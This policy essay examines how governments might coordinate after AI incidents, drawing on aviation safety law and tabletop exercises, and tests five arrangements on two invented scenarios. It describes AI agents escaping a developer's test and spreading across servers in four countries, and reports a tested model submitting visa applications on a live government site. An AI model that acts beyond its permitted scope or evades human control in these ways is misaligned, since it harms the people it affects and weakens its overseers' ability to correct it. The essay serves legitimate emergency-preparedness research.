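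A draft American bill would make developers preserve a model's weights and activity records after an incident. But it generally covers only incidents outside structured testing, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Developers should start preserving this evidence at the first credible alarm, including during tests, because the logs may be gone by the time lawyers agree on whether an incident qualifies.

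### Whether liability slows disclosure

Aviation offers some evidence that people report fewer incidents when they fear punishment. In December 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors later charged the air traffic controllers. Controllers filed about half as many incident reports in the following year, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. In 2001 Denmark gave controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year.

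The Danish law also made it an offence not to report, so the results cannot be credited to protection alone. Both cases also concern individual controllers, whereas an AI company has lawyers, investors and competitors to think about, and it may expect a lawsuit to cost more than a fine for staying silent.

The record for AI is mixed. Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, so Anthropic had fairly little to lose by disclosing them. OpenAI is facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Nobody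 can count the incidents that companies have not disclosed.

American criminal law may discourage companies from disclosing incidents. The main hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI system gets out of control. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who thinks companies can no longer claim ignorance because such attacks have happened several times. If courts accepted that argument, each incident a company disclosed would become evidence against it in the next case. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using a promptly filed report as proof of guilt, while still letting them use the logs and other evidence behind it. A company that hid an incident should not get this protection.

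### The objection that no-blame inquiries let companies off

In aviation, a no-blame safety investigation is easier to defend because a criminal investigation can also take place. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Dutch Safety Board. The board reported in October 2015 that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down, but did not say who had fired it. Police and prosecutors from five countries ran a separate criminal investigation, and in November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder. Although none of them has served the Dutch sentence, the lack of blame in the safety report did not protect them from prosecution.

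Safety and judicial investigations can still interfere with each other. When a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, Britain had a right to take part in the safety investigation because it had helped design the aircraft. British investigators complained that French judicial authorities had prevented them from properly examining some of the wreckage. A French court convicted Continental Airlines in 2010 over a metal strip that had fallen from one of its planes onto the runway, and an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2012. Judges need to secure evidence for a trial, but safety investigators may need to examine the same wreckage immediately to find out whether other aircraft are at risk.

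Digital evidence should be easier to share, since an exact copy of a log can go to both teams on the same day. Interviews are harder to share, because an engineer who ignored an alert may explain why to a safety investigator, but probably not if the recording goes straight to a prosecutor. The sensible division is to give both teams the logs, keep the safety interviews confidential, and let prosecutors question the engineer themselves.

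Aviation also relies on no-fault compensation, which AI lacks. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline on an international flight must compensate for a passenger's death in an accident, up to roughly $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. Families can claim more unless the airline shows that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. They therefore do not need the safety report to name a culprit before they receive any money.

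Victims of an AI incident usually have to prove that a particular company was at fault, which may be nearly impossible when several companies' systems interacted. In early 2025 the EU withdrew a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier. The experts at The Future Society's meeting suggested that governments consider liability without proof of fault for some serious incidents. Unless governments adopt something like it, victims will have good reason to object to a no-blame investigation, because they may not be paid unless they can prove fault.

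## Testing the arrangements on two invented AI incidents

Nuclear safety, banking, shipping and diplomacy suggest five ways to organise the response to an AI incident:

- one new agency that handles the whole response
- a joint plan that names a lead body for each task
- a college of home and host authorities for each developer
- a deconfliction forum like the one off Somalia
- a direct line between rival governments

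No real AI incident has properly tested any of these arrangements, but two invented ones can show where each would probably have problems. In the first, people fall ill in two countries and police suspect that an AI model helped the attackers. In the second, unauthorised AI agents are running on servers in four countries.

### Who proposes them for AI

The idea of a single agency is the oldest. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) mention a 2018 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation and a 2019 proposal, which they helped write, for specialised central agencies. Both concerned AI governance in general. For emergencies, Chatham House would start with rapid-response teams from the AI institutes of countries that already trust one another, such as members of the EU or the G7, and treats a formal crisis organisation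 only as a later possibility.

Chatham House also comes closest to proposing a joint plan. It wants governments to draft agreements in advance, as modules they can combine to suit a crisis. One of its models is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate. The draft was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For RAND, an American research organisation, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write and practise escalation protocols, and that developers, AI institutes and government departments coordinate better across borders. Unlike the nuclear organisations' joint plan, neither proposal assigns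 each task to a named body.

Nobody seems to have proposed a full college of supervisors for AI. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, come closest, suggesting that a few countries pilot cross-border "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under regulators' supervision. Financial regulators already do this through the Global Financial Innovation Network. A pilot would help AI regulators get to know one another, but emergency work would have to be added to it.

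For a forum, the most detailed proposal is in Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect coordination once prevention has failed. The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios of possible AI incidents.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for each scenario. A plan states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
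3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and overlaps.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

Companies with good plans might find it easier to win government contracts, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Members of the registry would share what they intended to do, unlike the navies off Somalia, which shared their current activities. Mengesha acknowledges that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence.

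Chatham House also recommends direct lines, citing the "red phone" that linked Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis. Direct lines are the only one of the five arrangements that the American and Chinese governments have agreed to for AI, which they did in September 2026.

### The argument over centralisation

Cihon and colleagues compared the histories of trade, environmental and other institutions, and found good arguments on both sides.

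A central body has more authority. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. One body should also cost less than several, because each separate body has to hire scarce AI experts, and poorer governments cannot afford to attend all of their meetings. Dividing a subject among several treaties can also produce contradictory policies. The ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs from 1987, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments did not resolve the conflict until the Kigali Amendment.

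However, central bodies take a long time to create. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years, and it took another eight to enter into force. Large memberships make agreement slower. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

A central body may also be unable to adapt to problems outside its original mission. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try again. It also gives lobbyists a single target, which makes it easier for an industry to capture. Many separate bodies are not necessarily less vulnerable to capture, because the largest companies can afford to send people to every forum and their critics cannot.

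For AI, the hardest problem is probably the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, since the United States and China would be unlikely to join an agency that could order their developers to stop a model.

The evidence on speed is mostly about how quickly institutions can be set up. During an incident, a single agency that already existed could well act faster than several bodies that first had to consult one another.

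In 2020, Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether existing bodies would coordinate and fill the gaps on their own. Those bodies mostly have not done so for emergency response. Two later papers still argue against waiting for a central body, although neither is a direct reply to Cihon and colleagues.

Mengesha considers global agreement unrealistic for now and would start with a registry in one country, between the United States and Britain, or among a few developers. Others could join later if the procedures were compatible. Mengesha prefers starting with an imperfect arrangement to waiting for a perfect one because institutions need time to learn. This is persuasive, but small groups leave outsiders unprotected. Members of a British–American arrangement might not have warned Australia about its Medicare portal.

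Chatham House recommends preparing now to use the opportunity a crisis could create. It says the response to the 2008 financial crash succeeded because the harm was shared, suitable institutions already existed, the causes were reasonably clear, and a few authorities could make decisions. The response to COVID-19 lacked these conditions. The response to an AI incident with a disputed cause might lack them too, so governments that fail to create an agency beforehand should not count on being able to create one after a disaster.

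### Exercises with officials

Officials and experts have practised responding to several invented AI incidents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

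The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents were responsible, the participants wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They recognised that they could not easily do both. All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis and to plan for rapid diplomacy. They also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

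This is the best evidence for a direct line, because a mistaken accusation in the first week could have alienated the partner the Americans needed in the second. But nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether China would have answered.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. An equally capable open-weight model later appeared, which took away most of the government's leverage.

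The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They wanted international help, but negotiations were too slow. They also had to consider whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

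Two sets of exercises involved disease. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes one held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 with 14 leaders and experts, including some from China. In the scenario, extremists used AI tools to help create a virus that eventually killed 60 million people. The discussion led to the conclusion that existing security institutions were not equipped for such threats, and that governments needed an official international forum to assess and address them.

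RAND ran a different scenario, an AI-assisted outbreak, ten times with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from the same series as the report on AI agents, found that participants' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. A central question was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The priority on surveillance suggests that much of the preparation for such an outbreak is ordinary public health work.

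Coordination was difficult even within one alliance. In a NATO exercise on AI-enabled attacks, the teams fell short of what a real crisis would require, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. One observer said government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", and participants struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a larger exercise, in which simulated attacks halted port cargo and cross-border trains. It tested the EU's cyber crisis plan at technical, operational and political levels, but used a conventional cyber scenario.

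These exercises are good evidence of what officials lack, especially thresholds, independent technical advice and contacts abroad. They are much weaker evidence of which arrangement would fill those gaps, because participants did not try competing arrangements.

### An outbreak in Spain and Morocco

Both invented incidents use the same times. Passing a message to an office with someone on duty takes one hour, and a developer needs six hours to search its records. A legal order takes 24 hours. Governments need 48 hours to agree on anything they have not settled beforehand.

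- Hour 0: A hospital in Spain reports several patients with a severe illness that doctors cannot identify.
- Hour 20: A hospital in Morocco reports the same illness in people who have not travelled.
- Hour 24: Both governments notify the WHO.
- Hour 36: Spanish police arrest two suspects. One of them has an account with an American company's AI model, but the phone does not show what they discussed with it.
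- Hour 40: A newspaper reports that AI created the disease.

Some of the response would be the same under any arrangement. Doctors and the WHO can start work without knowing the cause. The police suspect a crime, so they can have the account's records preserved through the contact points of the Budapest Convention, to which Spain, Morocco and the United States are all parties. The open questions are who examines the records, who checks whether other users received similar help, and who tells the public about AI's role.

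With one agency, the police call at hour 37 and the agency contacts the company at hour 38. At hour 44 the company confirms that the account exists but refuses to hand over the conversations. The agency orders the company to release them and has them by hour 68, provided that the United States has joined and accepted this power. If its charter lets it act only on confirmed AI incidents, however, the agency has to wait for evidence that only an investigation could provide. The agency could also clash with the WHO, since both might claim the right to declare an emergency, and its investigators might question the same suspects as the police.

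A joint plan reaches the company just as quickly. At hour 37 the coordinating office starts calling the other organisations. The WHO leads on the disease, INTERPOL links the police forces, and the AI institutes assess the model. When the newspaper story appears at hour 40, each organisation comments only on its own subject, so the WHO does not have to guess what the model did. But at hour 44 the coordinating office cannot overrule the company's refusal and has to ask the American authorities for an order, which arrives at hour 69. Doctors and investigators may also want the same patient samples, so the plan would need to settle in advance who gets them first.

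Under the college arrangement, Spain contacts the American home authority at hour 37. That authority knows the company and can order it to release the records by hour 68. Morocco may not be a member, because colleges usually include the countries where a company does most of its business. If it isn't, it would have to rely on Spain or spend 48 hours negotiating access to evidence about its own patients. If the suspects had also used another company's model, a second college would have to start the same work.

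The forum could be the fastest arrangement. Suppose the company had filed a plan to search for similar accounts whenever police *suspect* that someone has used its model to make a weapon. It would see the police notice at hour 37 and finish the search by hour 43, without waiting for a specific request. If its plan required *confirmed* use, the company would do nothing. The forum would also reveal that the Spanish and Moroccan police were asking for the same records, but it could not decide who should receive them.

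A direct line between Washington and Beijing would exclude both countries with patients. It would be useful if rumours spread that a foreign government had released the disease, or if the suspects had also used a Chinese model. Without those complications, other bodies would have to do almost all the work.

Even at hour 68, the conversations may not settle whether the model made any difference. If they contain only information from ordinary textbooks, experts could disagree. Chatham House drew the lesson from COVID-19 that cooperation is hardest when the origin of a crisis is in dispute and governments can blame a particular actor. The health response should therefore not depend on proving that AI helped. Governments could leave the question of deliberate release to the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, but they would still need to decide who examines the model.

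### Unauthorised agents in four countries

- Hour 0: Germany's cyber team finds AI agents on a cloud company's servers. Nobody admits to running them.
- Hour 3: Teams in Brazil and Singapore find the same agents.
- Hour 6: A cloud company in China finds them too.
- Hour 8: A Brazilian hospital group loses its appointment system.

The agents came from a test at an American developer, whose staff have not noticed. The agents run on copies of its model, so the developer can identify them and give advice but cannot switch them off. Each of the four countries has to do that on its own territory.

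Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a framework for deciding how forcefully to respond. If people lose control by accident, for example because many systems are interacting too fast to oversee, automatic "circuit breakers" should separate the systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading. If a system is deliberately working against human control, officials should escalate in steps, each requiring more senior approval than the last, and keep the measures in place until the threat is gone. The most disruptive measures are justified only when the incident threatens at least as much harm as they would cause.

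In this case, four governments would have to make that judgement, each with different evidence. Germany might see an accident while Brazil, where a hospital group is in trouble, sees an attack. Gruetzemacher says one of the framework's main limitations is that it does not discuss international coordination, and adds that no single nation could manage a major distributed incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

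The governments would want to know whose agents these are before agreeing on a response. Under the timing rules, the five arrangements would produce an answer at very different times.

| Arrangement | Route to the developer | Developer identified |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | The German team tells the agency, which asks all leading developers to check | Hour 8 |
| Joint plan | The German team tells the coordinating office, which asks all leading developers to check | Hour 8 |
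| College | A legal order produces the cloud company's records, which show Germany which home authority to call | Hour 32 |
| Forum | The German team posts a notice that every member sees | Hour 7 |
| Direct line | The Chinese cloud company tells its government, which tells Washington, which asks American developers | Hour 15 |

The college is slow because it is organised around a developer and nobody knows which developer to call. If the agents doubled every six hours, 16 times as many would be running at hour 32 as at hour 8. Germany could avoid the delay by asking every home authority at once, but if all four countries did this for ten developers, they would send 40 requests to identify the developer.

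The college becomes more useful once everyone knows that the developer is American, because the home authority can then require the developer to share advice on recognising the agents. But the American authorities would have to improvise. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

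The next task is to shut the agents down everywhere at about the same time. An agency could set a time, but only its members would have to follow it. If China had not joined, the agents on Chinese servers could keep running while the other governments spent 48 hours negotiating.

Under a joint plan, the coordinating office could suggest a time to disconnect systems but could not enforce it. Brazil might want to disconnect immediately to protect its hospitals, while Germany might want two more hours to save evidence. The plan could settle this in advance by letting any country disconnect systems when lives are at risk, provided it first copies the evidence if it can.

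In a forum, each team could post its intended shutdown time. Germany would see that Brazil planned to act at hour 9 and could save what it needed before then. China might be more willing to join a forum, as it did off Somalia, than an agency. But nobody would have to help Brazil restore its appointment system.

The direct line would help the American and Chinese governments avoid blaming each other. If technical staff could use it without permission, China might send its question at hour 7. If the two governments first had to agree on whether this was an incident, 48 hours could pass. Germany, Brazil and Singapore would hear nothing unless one of the two chose to tell them.

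European responders could also lose access to their tools. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that the EU needs real-time monitoring of AI agents, more investment in AI defences and less dependence on American frontier models. If the German team used an American model to analyse the agents, an export order like the one of June 2026 could cut off that model during the response. Any of the five arrangements would therefore need a rule that keeps defenders' access open during an incident.

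### Where each arrangement would fall short

The table combines the results of both incidents. "Evidence" means something similar happened in an exercise or another field, or the entry follows from the terms of an existing arrangement. "Inference" means the entry rests only on reasoning about the invented incidents.

| Arrangement | Task left undone | Task done twice | Task in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
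| One agency | Containing agents in countries that have not joined (evidence: strict international rules have tended to limit membership) | Questioning the suspects, by the agency and the police (inference) | Declaring an emergency, if the WHO can also do so (inference) |
| Joint plan | Compelling an unwilling company (evidence: the nuclear plan gives no organisation new powers) | Little (evidence: humanitarian clusters reduced duplication) | Handing over evidence and samples between teams (evidence: coordination between clusters was poor) |
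| College | Finding the developer of unidentified agents (inference) | Asking developers to check, if every host country sends its own requests (inference) | Acting against a company that the home government supports (evidence: officials in the European exercises faced this conflict) |
| Deconfliction forum | Helping a victim when no member volunteers (evidence: the forum off Somalia could not order a navy to act) | Little among members that share their plans (evidence: navies spread out their convoys) | Deciding whether a suspicion is enough to activate a company's plan (inference) |
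| Direct line | Warning and helping other countries (evidence: the US–China announcements promised neither) | Analysing the same agents, once in each country (inference) | Deciding who is to blame, and so whether to cooperate (evidence: RAND's four runs and earlier US–China crises) |
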